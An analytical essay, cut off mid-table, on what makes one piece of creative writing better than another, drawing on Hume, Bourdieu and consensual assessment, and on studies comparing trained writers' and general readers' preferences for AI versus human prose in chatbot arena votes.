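The simplest standard is that the better story is the one most readers prefer. Stories are for readers, so it is hard to see how a story that no reader would ever enjoy could be good. The philosopher David Hume gave a strong argument for this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), though it was only part of his account. He wrote that nobody can work out the rules of composition by pure reasoning, because they are only observations of what has pleased people in many countries and ages. So if readers enjoy the very feature of a story that critics condemn, the critics' rule is wrong.

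On this view, each arena vote is a small sample of quality itself. The vote for A can be wrong only in the ways an answer to an opinion poll can. The visitor may have pressed the wrong button, have unusual tastes, or have skimmed past something that would have changed their mind.

Even researchers who measure popularity tend to treat it as different from quality. In *LitBench* (2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues compare pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum by their upvotes, but call upvotes "an imperfect proxy for creative quality" because they may also reflect the community's norms. Someone who defines quality as what readers in general prefer could answer that the forum's members are just an unrepresentative sample of readers.

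It is harder to explain why people distinguish between liking a book and thinking it good. Someone may love a thriller but call it badly written, or reread a childhood favourite and decide it was never much good. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern complains that AI researchers' models of preference predict only mass popularity and ignore differences between people, which rewards the lowest common denominator.

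The defender can reply that quality depends on considered preferences, meaning what readers would choose after reading both stories carefully and comparing them with others they know. That deals with the case of the childhood favourite. But requiring care, experience and comparison also excludes many actual voters and brings the view close to Hume's.

### What good judges agree on

Hume thought that people's immediate pleasure was often a poor guide to a work's merits. He wrote that a "flutter or hurry of thought" on first reading hides how the parts of a work fit together, and that some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. His standard was therefore the joint verdict of judges with good sense, delicacy, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

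Hume used "delicacy" to mean the ability to notice small things, and he illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of good wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

If Hume is right, an arena vote records how one reader responded, and it is evidence of quality only to the extent that the reader has the five traits. The vote for A would be an error if practised readers studied both stories and agreed that B was better. But Hume thought two readers could also disagree without either being wrong, because of differences in age, temperament or culture. He suggested that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

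Critics have objected that this standard is circular, because good writing is whatever good judges approve of, and good judges are the people who approve of good writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* gives the usual reply, that the five traits identify good judges without reference to their verdicts. An arena could ask how much fiction a voter reads, for example, or whether the voter works for a model maker. But according to the same entry, someone still has to decide whether a judge's taste is delicate enough or whether the judge has made the right comparisons.

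Hume's key suggests a partial solution. A researcher could plant a contradiction in a story and see which readers notice it. This would test delicacy without relying on anyone's taste, though it wouldn't show how much the contradiction harms the story.

### Whether expert taste is a mark of class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984), in *Distinction*, challenged the authority of such judges. He cited surveys in which people's preferences in literature, painting and music closely followed their education and, to a lesser extent, their social origin. He argued that educated taste values form over function, and that this attitude comes more easily to people with comfortable lives. He wrote that working-class audiences want to become involved with the characters and reject experiments that prevent it.

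On this view, a preference for ghost story B may mainly reflect the reader's schooling. Calling B "better" would then present a difference in class as a difference in merit. Agreement among experts would not show that B is better, since people with similar educations would tend to agree anyway.

The natural reply is that where a taste comes from doesn't settle whether it is sound. Education also affects who can follow a mathematical proof. Bourdieu himself described appreciating art as a kind of decoding, with a code people have to learn. Trained readers may therefore notice things that are really in the text, such as the link between B's first and last lines.

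Bourdieu's argument is stronger against the importance that trained readers give to what they notice. The link between those lines is a fact about the story, but this doesn't show that the link matters more than a good scare. Hume would have to count class bias as a prejudice, so his standard calls for judges from varied backgrounds. If those judges still agreed, class alone would be a poor explanation for their agreement.

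### Turning agreement into a measurement

Psychologists have a practical version of the joint verdict. In 1982 Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, under which a product is creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative" (quoted in Cseh and Jeffries, *A Scattered CAT*, 2019). The judges use their own criteria, so researchers can avoid the long dispute over what creativity is.

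*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out the rules. The judges must know the field, work alone and receive no training or criteria from the researcher. They rate the works relative to one another rather than to the greatest works in the field, and each judge sees them in a different random order. For a new task, researchers also ask for separate ratings of technical skill and, where appropriate, aesthetic appeal, to check that "creative" doesn't just mean "well made". They then calculate the reliability of the panel's average ratings, which is near 0 if the judges' ratings are unrelated and near 1 if a similar panel would give almost the same averages. They usually require at least 0.70.

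Amabile at first called the judges experts, but she and her colleagues later required only that judges be familiar with the field. For instance, children and adults from many backgrounds can rate paper collages reliably. Writing seems to require more familiarity, and poetry more than stories.

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues asked ten published poets and 106 students to rate 205 short poems. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) compared ten professional writers' ratings of 205 short stories with those of 106 students and those of 41 "quasi-experts" (trainee teachers, English teachers and students of creativity research). The last column of this table converts each correlation into the chance that the two groups' average ratings would favour the same work from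 a randomly chosen pair, assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve.

| Works | Judges compared with the ten experts | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 106 students | 0.22 | 57% |
| Stories | 10 random students (average) | 0.56 | 69% |
| Stories | 106 students | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stories | 41 quasi-experts | 0.89 | 85% |

For stories, a larger crowd came closer to the experts. For poems, even a crowd of 106 students agreed with the poets only slightly more often than chance. Random error can't explain this, because the students' average ratings had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the poets. The students' reliability was higher because there were so many of them, and in panels of ten it would have been only 0.58. As a group, the students therefore had a stable taste that differed from the poets', and the same might be true of an arena's voters.

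Reliability can't show which group was right. Kaufman and colleagues assume the experts were, because their technique treats experts as the final authority on what is creative in their field. The technique applies Hume's standard without proving it. It doesn't answer Bourdieu either. Five of the ten professional writers had master's degrees in creative writing and three others had doctorates in English, so their agreement could reflect shared skill, shared schooling or both.

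The students also had only ten minutes to write each three-line haiku about science fiction, and the judges rated only creativity. Experts and students might agree more, or less, about polished prose from two leading chatbots.

In *Beyond New and Appropriate* (2012), Kaufman and Baer suggest quasi-experts as a possible compromise when experts are too scarce or expensive. The story results support this. But Cseh and Jeffries, who consider a wider range of tasks, conclude that expertise only sometimes increases agreement, and that it isn't clear when or why. In one study they cite, three novices agreed about fashion illustrations as closely as three experts did.

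### Success at what the writer or client set out to do

Another approach is to judge a text by its purpose. The philosopher Noël Carroll argues that critics should evaluate works and give reasons for their verdicts, according to Goldman's (2009) review of his book *On Criticism*. The reasons concern what Carroll calls success value, which PopMatters' *On Criticism by Noel Carroll* describes as how closely artists come to achieving their own goals. According to a passage quoted in Words and Objects' *Beyond comparison* (2015), Carroll thinks critics can find general principles of success in the purposes of each art form and genre. On this view, a limerick can succeed without the gravity of an elegy.

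When a chatbot writes the text, the prompt supplies the aim. This standard gives the best case for arena votes, because the visitor who votes also wrote the prompt and knows better than any outside expert what it was meant to achieve. Choosing A looks like an error because the visitor asked for 300 words and got 500, but it may have been the right choice if the length was only a rough guide and the visitor mainly wanted to be scared. If the prompt is just "write a poem", there is hardly any aim to judge by.

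But a text can succeed at something trivial. A birthday card verse may do everything its buyer wanted, while an ambitious novel may fall short of its author's hopes and still be better writing. Carroll's defenders can reply that critics may also judge the aim, by asking what the genre is for and how much the writer attempted. Critics then need a standard for aims, which the writer's intentions can't provide. Words and Objects similarly suggests that the real dispute about criticism in general may be less about whether to evaluate art than about which standards to use.

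### Several standards, none above the rest

Perhaps no single standard determines which piece of writing is better. A story can be frightening, concise, original or moving, and there may be no correct way to weigh one merit against another. Suppose careful readers give story A 8 out of 10 for fright and 4 for craft, and give story B 5 for fright and 8 for craft. A has the higher total only if fright counts for more than 57% (4/7) of the mark, and nothing about fright or craft determines how much each should count.

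An arena vote then depends on both how good the answers are and what the voter cares about, so the winner can depend on the mix of voters even if everyone agrees on all four marks. A voter can still make an error, but only by their own standard. If someone who values craft votes for A because they missed the point of B's last line, that is an error, but the same vote from someone who simply wanted a scare is not. A tie vote is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the two stories are equally good or that they are good in different ways.

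This view still permits firm verdicts. A third story with 4 for fright and 3 for craft is worse than both A and B, whatever weight each merit gets. Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, and someone who accepts several standards can agree if Milton is better by every standard that a reader could reasonably defend. But they reject the assumption that every pair of texts has a winner, so on this view the facts don't support a complete ranking from first to last.

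### A bedtime story for one child

All these standards can leave out what a text means to one particular reader. Suppose a father asks a chatbot for a bedtime story for Mina, who is four and moving house tomorrow. One answer is about Mina and her toy rabbit, who say goodnight to each room of the old house and then to each room of the new one. The plot is predictable, and every paragraph ends with the same sentence. The other answer is about a lighthouse keeper who collects shadows. It is original, its voice is consistent, and its ending is unsettling.

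A panel of trained writers might well choose the lighthouse story for its literary quality, meaning its merit as skilled readers judge it. But the lighthouse story keeps Mina awake, and she asks for the rabbit story every night for a month. The rabbit story has more reader value, meaning what a text gives the person who reads or hears it.

Part of that value is literary merit. Hume held that critics must put themselves in the position of the intended audience, and a panel that did so might admire how the repetition calms a frightened child. But even a perfect judge of bedtime stories would find only part of the story's value to Mina. If the father read the same story to a child with a different name, no rabbit and no new house, its literary quality would be the same, but it would lose most of its value to the listener.

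Adults form such attachments too. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) argues that people can love particular songs, novels or places as important parts of their lives, and that trying to acquire a perfect critic's taste could weaken those bonds. If so, Mina's father would have no reason to teach her to stop preferring the rabbit story, even if every good judge ranked it second.

An arena vote would not measure either quality separately. The father would vote, not Mina, and probably before bedtime. His choice would combine his own taste in stories with a guess about hers.

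## Do trained writers and general readers prefer the same prose?

Trained writers and general readers can disagree about which of two passages is better written, even when both groups read the same pairs without knowing who wrote them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared literary imitations by trained writers with those by chatbots. Trained writers mostly preferred the human versions, while general readers leaned towards the chatbots'. When the researchers trained a chatbot further on a single author's books, both groups preferred its version to the human one.

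### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts degree in creative writing at a leading American university. They also chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf and Han Kang. For each author, three writers each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in that author's style, using 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of the content required. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt.

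The second part of the experiment used fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, which GPT-4o summarised. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. They excluded the passage that the human writers had imitated from the training data. Each copy wrote one new excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs in total. Training a copy and generating 100,000 words with it would typically cost about $81.

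The 28 writers also judged the excerpts, but never their own. The researchers recruited another 516 judges through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. These general readers had college degrees and came from the United States or Britain. Three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged which excerpt in each pair was better written and which came closer to the original author's style. They made 10,920 judgements, half on writing quality and half on style.

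### Opposite preferences, until fine-tuning

These are the results on writing quality. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI text and one below 1 favours the human text.

| AI text | Judges | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Choices for the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | Trained writers | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.28 | 27% |
| Ordinary prompting | General readers | 1.82 | 1.53 to 2.15 | 57% |
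| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 | 1.16 to 3.02 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 4.41 to 6.66 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. When general readers chose the fine-tuned text 70% of the time, its odds of winning were 70 to 30, or 2.33. The human text's odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Chakrabarty and colleagues entered each judgement into their model twice, once for each excerpt, so their odds ratio compares these two figures:

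2.33 / 0.43 = 5.4

The researchers describe trained writers' preference for human text under ordinary prompting as six- to eight-fold, but that figure is the square of the ordinary odds. The writers chose the human text on quality about 2.7 times as often as the AI text, which is still a clear preference. That preference would put the human text 170 points ahead on Arena's scale, whereas general readers' choices would put it about 50 points behind.

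Fine-tuning changed trained writers' choices much more than general readers'. The AI's share of choices rose by 31 percentage points among trained writers and by 13 among general readers. On style, trained writers chose the AI excerpt 29% of the time before fine-tuning and 74% after. General readers had no preference on style under ordinary prompting, but chose the fine-tuned text 80% of the time.

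One passage shows the effect of fine-tuning. In an imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man comes out to everyone he knows by email and finds their mild replies disappointing. GPT-4o compared the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and finished by explaining that the story had no drama. All three trained writers who judged the pair preferred the human version, and they criticised GPT-4o's laboured images and its habit of explaining its meaning. The fine-tuned model wrote the scene in a crude, comic and much more distinctive voice. All three trained writers who compared that version with the same human excerpt preferred the AI's.

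Results for the fine-tuned models varied by author. With both groups of judges combined, the AI's share of quality preferences ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed. Since each author's model wrote only one excerpt, luck may explain some of this range. The published intervals account for readers who judged several pairs, but not for the fine-tuned results coming from only 30 AI texts, so they are probably too narrow as estimates of how such models would do in general.

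### A second paper on the same experiment

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. It lists 131 general readers, as did the first version of the original study. Under ordinary prompting, the majority of trained writers judging each pair preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 73% of individual choices. The majority figure is higher because voting amplifies a shared preference.

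The smaller sample also led to a different conclusion about fine-tuning. With 131 general readers, the two groups' preferences on fine-tuned text did not differ significantly, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggested that fine-tuning had made AI writing indistinguishable from human writing even to trained writers. With 516 general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI text, but general readers did so by a clearly wider margin.

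The second paper's main contribution is its analysis of the judges' reasons. Judges had to explain each choice in a few sentences. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and described emotional effects in broad terms such as "moving" or "powerful". Trained writers gave longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and more often quoted particular lines. They wrote about the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and whether an image suited the scene.

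The same feature could therefore appeal to one group and put off the other. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though Wallace was known for very long sentences. A trained writer praised the fine-tuned Tulathimutte excerpt for its narrator's eccentric voice, while a general reader found it hard to grasp and preferred the simpler human version. Ease of reading is a merit, so the general reader was not necessarily wrong. The researchers had asked which excerpt was better written, and the two groups seem to have understood the question differently.

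In interviews after the experiment, 21 of the trained writers discussed examples in which they had chosen AI text, so the division between the two groups wasn't complete. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and passed over something more unusual. Others said they had lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. The interviews took place after the writers had learned which excerpts came from a machine, so their doubts don't show that their original choices were wrong.

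### Does low agreement mean careless readers?

Trained writers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Trained writers agreed with each other about quality more than general readers did under ordinary prompting (kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08). If we count each judgement as a choice of human or AI text, two trained writers agreed on about 77% of pairs, against 60% expected by chance. Two general readers agreed on about 55%, against 51% by chance.

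A kappa near zero could mean that readers choose at random or that they have firm but different tastes. If half of the readers always chose the more ornate passage and half always chose the plainer one, two randomly chosen readers would agree about half the time, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. Kappa can't distinguish the two cases because it compares different readers with one another, but they could be distinguished by asking the same readers again a month later.

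Kappa also leaves out agreement that comes from a shared overall preference. If every reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI text in every pair, kappa would be zero despite that strong preference. It measures whether readers agree on which pairs are exceptions. After the AI was fine-tuned, trained writers split more evenly between AI and human text, but their kappa on quality rose to 0.67 because they agreed more about which AI excerpts had succeeded and which had failed.

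Varied taste may explain part of general readers' low agreement, since voters in Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena valued tables and emoji quite differently. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, particularly where two excerpts were about equally good. But random choice can't fully explain it, because readers favoured the fine-tuned text 70% of the time rather than about half. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

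The standard formula for the reliability of an average suggests that a crowd of general readers has a stable preference, which matters more for an arena than whether individual readers agree. With a kappa of 0.08, the average verdict of 19 general readers has a reliability of about 0.62, close to the 0.68 for three trained writers with a kappa of 0.41. A large enough crowd can therefore produce a steady verdict even if its members often disagree, though that verdict may differ from the experts', as the students' did for poems in Kaufman and colleagues' study.

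The trained writers' agreement also doesn't prove that they were right. They all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and most had studied in similar programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon note that "show, don't tell" was once a slogan of such programmes, and one judge rejected an AI excerpt because the human version showed while the AI version told. The 28 trained writers who judged the excerpts had also written the human ones. Some of their preference for human text may have been a preference for work by people who shared their standards.

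### What clichés explain

Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that trained writers disliked the habits of AI prose, especially clichés. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to list the clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers checked the list separately, and the team kept only the phrases both accepted. An excerpt's cliché density was the percentage of its words in those phrases.

They also ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. Under ordinary prompting, trained writers chose excerpts with a low score of 0.1 about 69% of the time and those with a high score of 0.9 about 31% of the time, according to the researchers' model. General readers leaned the other way, choosing the low-scoring excerpts 44% of the time and the high-scoring ones 56% of the time.

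The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between a high Pangram score and losing the comparison could be explained by features of style. Among trained writers, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link. Together with two other features, it accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, which was not statistically significant.

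The first figure suggests that clichés were a modest part of the problem. Pangram flagged 97% of the AI excerpts written with ordinary prompting and none of the human ones, so its score almost always showed whether a person or an AI had written the text. In effect, about a sixth of trained writers' preference for human text was associated with its having fewer clichés. Most of the preference must have had other causes, and the judges' explanations suggest some, such as a weak narrative voice or an ending that explains itself.

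The second figure is harder to interpret because Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts (3%). That left the researchers with almost no evidence of how trained writers would react to a fine-tuned excerpt that still looked like AI, and their estimate of how often one would win ranges from 37% to 89%. The result fits the theory that fine-tuning worked by removing clichés, but it would also fit if fine-tuning had improved the voice and the clichés mattered little. An editor could test the theory by removing only the clichés from ordinary AI excerpts and showing both versions to new judges.

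If general readers don't mind the habits that trained writers dislike, their votes give model makers little reason to remove those habits. This is a concern for arenas, though the evidence is indirect. The researchers did not run the mediation analysis for general readers, because they had no dislike of AI-sounding text to explain.

### Two kinds of reader in earlier studies

Earlier studies of AI writing had conflicting results. General readers often rated it as highly as human work or higher, while critics and professional writers preferred the human work. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain the conflict by examining what individual readers value, using five datasets that together covered 1,471 stories and synopses and 101 readers.

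The researchers measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, changes in emotional tone and how predictable the wording was to a language model. For each reader, they trained a separate program to predict which of two texts the reader had rated higher, based on the differences in these features. They then identified the features that most influenced each program's predictions and grouped readers with similar patterns.

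The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, responded mainly to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how feeling rose and fell over the story. This division resembles the one in the explanations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, although the two teams used different readers, texts and methods.

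The match is encouraging, but the datasets make it hard to isolate the effect of expertise. Each had only one kind of reader:

| Texts | Number of texts | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by people and a small AI model | 122 | 68 business students |
| Stories by people and several AI systems | 1,056 | 10 paid online workers |
| Stories from a single prompt | 65 | 10 literature students |
| Stories from *The New Yorker* and AI stories with the same plots | 48 | 7 critics and writers |
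| Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 180 | 6 critics |

The critics rated *New Yorker* stories while the business students rated synopses, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from the texts or from the questions each study asked. Only 13 critics and writers took part. The method also cannot show whether a reader liked a feature, only how much it helped to predict the reader's choices, so someone who loves long sentences and someone who hates them could look the same. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence of a difference between groups, because both groups judged the same pairs.

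Marco and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which general readers preferred AI-generated poems to poems by canonical authors such as Shakespeare. We can infer little from this about what poets would have chosen, since students and published poets hardly agreed about the short poems in Kaufman and colleagues' study. Readers who value ease are also likely to rate a poem poorly if it takes several readings to understand.

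### A newspaper quiz and a newer experiment

In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a similar comparison, a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson that showed readers five pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair read better. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, an online commentary on the quiz, explains that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own version of each human passage. Some of the human passages came from well-known books, such as Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text.

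Chakrabarty and colleagues regard the quiz as independent support for their findings. The AI's 54% average is close to the 57% they found among general readers under ordinary prompting, and Claude Opus 4.5 was a much newer model than the three they had tested. But the quiz used only five pairs of passages, and a large number of readers can't make up for that. Readers split evenly over *Blood Meridian*. If 70% had chosen McCarthy, the AI's average would have fallen from 54% to 50%.

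The choice of passages matters a great deal. One blogger who took the quiz objected in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that an AI had chosen the human samples, that not all of them were especially good and that many readers of modern American poetry would recognise one immediately. FlowingData (2026) noted that such short passages don't require sustained coherence and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers. Another critic, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, called the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" but doubted that anyone would deny its basic result. The published total combines all readers, so it doesn't show whether trained writers chose differently.

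A 2026 Villanova University study in *Judgment and Decision Making* used whole stories. *The Beijing News* (2026) reported that the study had 1,682 readers and used three human stories and three AI versions based on them. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *Les lecteurs croient préférer les auteurs humains, mais notent mieux ChatGPT* that readers found ChatGPT's stories more gripping and better written. This preference was weaker when a story was labeled as written by AI.

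The study is some evidence that general readers prefer AI prose in whole stories as well as in fragments, though it tested only three pairs of stories. The effect of the label matters less for Arena, whose visitors already know that both answers come from AI, than for anyone who uses blind votes to predict which books people would buy or enjoy. Outside an experiment, readers often know who the author is.

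### Would the two groups rank chatbots differently?

All these studies compare AI writing with human writing, but an arena compares AI models with each other. Trained writers and general readers could disagree completely about whether AI writes better than people and still rank the chatbots identically. For example, both groups might score three chatbots at 1,100, 1,050 and 1,000, while trained writers score human text at 1,200 and general readers score it at 950.

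The results for individual models allow an indirect test. Chakrabarty and colleagues report how often each model's excerpts beat the human ones on quality:

| Model | Wins among trained writers | Wins among general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

We can compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o through their results against the human text, just as Arena compares models through shared opponents. Trained writers' choices put Claude about 200 points ahead, which means these writers should prefer it in roughly 76% of direct comparisons. General readers' choices put GPT-4o ahead by less than 20 points, which is too little to distinguish from a tie. An arena of general readers might therefore not have shown the large difference that trained writers saw.

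The same calculation suggests that general readers were less sensitive to fine-tuning. Their choices put the fine-tuned GPT-4o about 60 points above the ordinary version, compared with about 300 points for trained writers. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned version, but a ranking by general readers would have made the improvement look minor.

These estimates are rough. Each of the three prompted models produced only 50 excerpts and was compared with different human excerpts, and the fine-tuned versions covered only 30 of the 50 authors. Comparing chatbots indirectly, through their results against human text, could also exaggerate some differences between them. For example, clichés may count heavily against a chatbot when the other passage has none, but they can't decide a comparison between two chatbots that use them equally. Bakshi and colleagues found a related problem in Arena's votes,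 where scores based on other opponents gave slightly wrong predictions for similar models.

The models in the main experiment are also old. In the first version of their paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues expected their results to hold for later models, arguing that AI writing had not improved over time. Their fine-tuning results give reason to doubt that expectation. The gap between the two groups' choices shrank from 30 percentage points to 12 when the AI text changed, so the gap depended on the text as well as the readers. Newer models may have lost some of the habits that trained writers disliked in GPT-4o, or picked up others.

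The length of the excerpts is less of a problem for the many Arena requests, such as one for a 300-word ghost story, that call for a text of about the same length. But an excerpt doesn't need an ending, and the instructions supplied its events, so the judges could compare sentences, voice and pacing, but not the ability to invent a plot.

A direct test would show trained writers and general readers answers to the same prompts from the same current models. It would need enough judgements from trained writers to score each model separately, so that the two groups' rankings could be compared. Some readers would also have to judge the same pairs twice, to show whether general readers' disagreements reflect lasting tastes.

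## What does a single side-by-side vote miss in a story or poem?

In an arena, even a skilled reader can judge only one text from each model, compared on the spot. Some merits of a story become clear only at the end, on a second reading, or after several stories by the same writer. Readers also need several stories to notice some faults, such as a trick the writer repeats.

### How long do voters read?

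Two 300-word ghost stories take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute. Surge AI, a data company that competes with Arena and has its own ranking of AI writing, claims that Arena's users often compare answers for only a few seconds, but it gives no data. It argues that such quick comparisons favour confident prose and polished formatting over coherence, restraint and depth. The public log that Chen and colleagues used to study rising standards has only one timestamp per battle, so it can't be used to work out how long users spent reading.

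Studies elsewhere suggest that people who have agreed to evaluate chatbots take about a minute per judgment, and visitors to a free website may be less patient. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing a single answer, or 55 seconds if the chatbot had asked them clarifying questions. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), 12 people took a median of 63 seconds to choose between answers, though individual medians ranged from 21 to 137 seconds.

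A few arenas check that voters have had time to take in both answers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots trained by AI agents and counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. They discarded 394 of 1,685 first-round votes for all reasons combined, so at least about 77% passed the reading-time check. However, some of these voters were at a research conference on language models and may have read more carefully than most. TTS Arena, a site that compares synthetic voices, doesn't let visitors vote until they have listened to enough of each clip, according to its rules (*Voting*).

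Arena measures how long users spend in at least one of its arenas. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), Chi, Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work at Arena, describe a dataset of AI-built websites that keeps only battles in which the user spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists filters for text votes, but these mostly target bots and repeated prompts and do not include a minimum reading time. Arena could test Surge AI's claim by publishing how long its text voters take. Until then the claim is unproven, but even a full minute is too short to read two 300-word stories properly.

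### The end of the story

People who spend a minute on two answers may still not finish reading them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that readers had to uncover it with the mouse. They paid 300 people to choose the more helpful of two answers and recorded which words each person uncovered. Readers seldom skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. They often seem to have made up their minds partway through.

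Reading only part of the text did little visible harm in the experiment, since people who had read less didn't disagree with each other more. But the answers averaged only about 135 words and dealt with requests such as how to flavour beef patties, where the last sentence rarely matters. In a quiet ghost story, the last line can change the meaning of the first, and a voter who stops two-thirds of the way through has read a story in which little happens.

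First impressions can also depend on how quickly the words appear. Chatbots normally display an answer gradually as they write it. In March 2026, compar:IA, an arena run by the French Ministry of Culture, began reusing stored answers to save money when visitors typed the same prompt. It randomly showed these visitors either a new answer, which appeared gradually, or a stored one from the same model, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds.

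In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. The texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called them superficial 12 percentage points more often, and incorrect 7 points more often, when they appeared at once. Voters may have skimmed the block of text or assumed that less work had gone into it, but the study can't distinguish these explanations.

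Many of the prompts were short factual questions, such as one about the capital of France, so the effect may differ in size for fiction. The effect also arises only when one answer appears almost instantly, and nothing suggests that Arena's text battles work this way. But the voters cited the substance of the answers even though delivery had strongly influenced their choice, so a voter's stated reasons don't prove that the voter read carefully.

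Coherence over many pages is harder still to judge in a battle. Surge AI describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, a mistake readers notice only if they remember the booth. Voters also rarely follow a story through several instalments. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), only 11% of 137,293 battles on compar:IA had gone beyond one exchange when the visitor voted. On Arena, LMArena classed about 18% of new prompts in mid-2025 as part of a longer conversation. A model that writes excellent openings but loses track of the plot in later chapters could therefore rank high in Creative Writing.

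### One reader at one moment

In a battle, only the person who wrote the prompt reads the responses and votes, but the text is often meant for someone else. A letter of condolence is for the widow, a wedding speech is for the guests, and the story about the rabbit is for Mina.

Because an arena collects only one vote on each pair of texts, it also can't show whether other readers would agree about a particular poem. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to compare each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and the participants often disagreed about which answer was better.

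The vote also comes too early to measure much of a text's reader value. The public log contains the vote, the length of the answers and some labels for the prompt, but nothing about what the visitor did later, such as whether they finished the story, remembered it a week later or sent it to a friend. An arena would record the first pleasure of florid writing but miss both the tiredness that Hume expected to follow and Mina's nightly requests for the rabbit story.

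### The same trick in every story

A vote on one story can't penalise a model for repetition. Suppose a model sometimes reveals in the last line that the narrator has been dead all along, and a story with this twist beats an equally good story without it 60% of the time. If the model uses the twist in every story, it wins 60% of battles against a rival that never does, which puts it 70 points ahead on Arena's scale. If it uses the twist in one story in ten, it wins 51% and leads by 7 points. The model scores highest when it always uses the twist, even though anyone who had read ten of its stories could predict the ending of the next.

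Voters could mark down the habit if they saw it often enough to recognise it. But Arena draws its anonymous pairs from hundreds of models, so few people see one model write several similar stories. If every model picked up the same twist, voters might well tire of all of them. They would then vote "both are bad" more often, which wouldn't lower any model relative to the others.

### Counting repetition

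Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, measured repetition by giving each model the same task up to ten times. "Slop" is a common name for stiff, repetitive AI prose. The researchers wrote 112 tasks, covering emails, essays, workplace chats and social media posts, and collected 19,928 texts from 18 models. They scored four features from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more slop:

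| Feature | What raises the score | Weight in total | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Exceeding the length the task asked for | 35% | 3 to 19 |
| Openers | Starting repeated attempts with the same five words | 30% | 25 to 91 |
| Rhythm | Paragraphs more uniform in length than in human writing | 20% | 1 to 18 |
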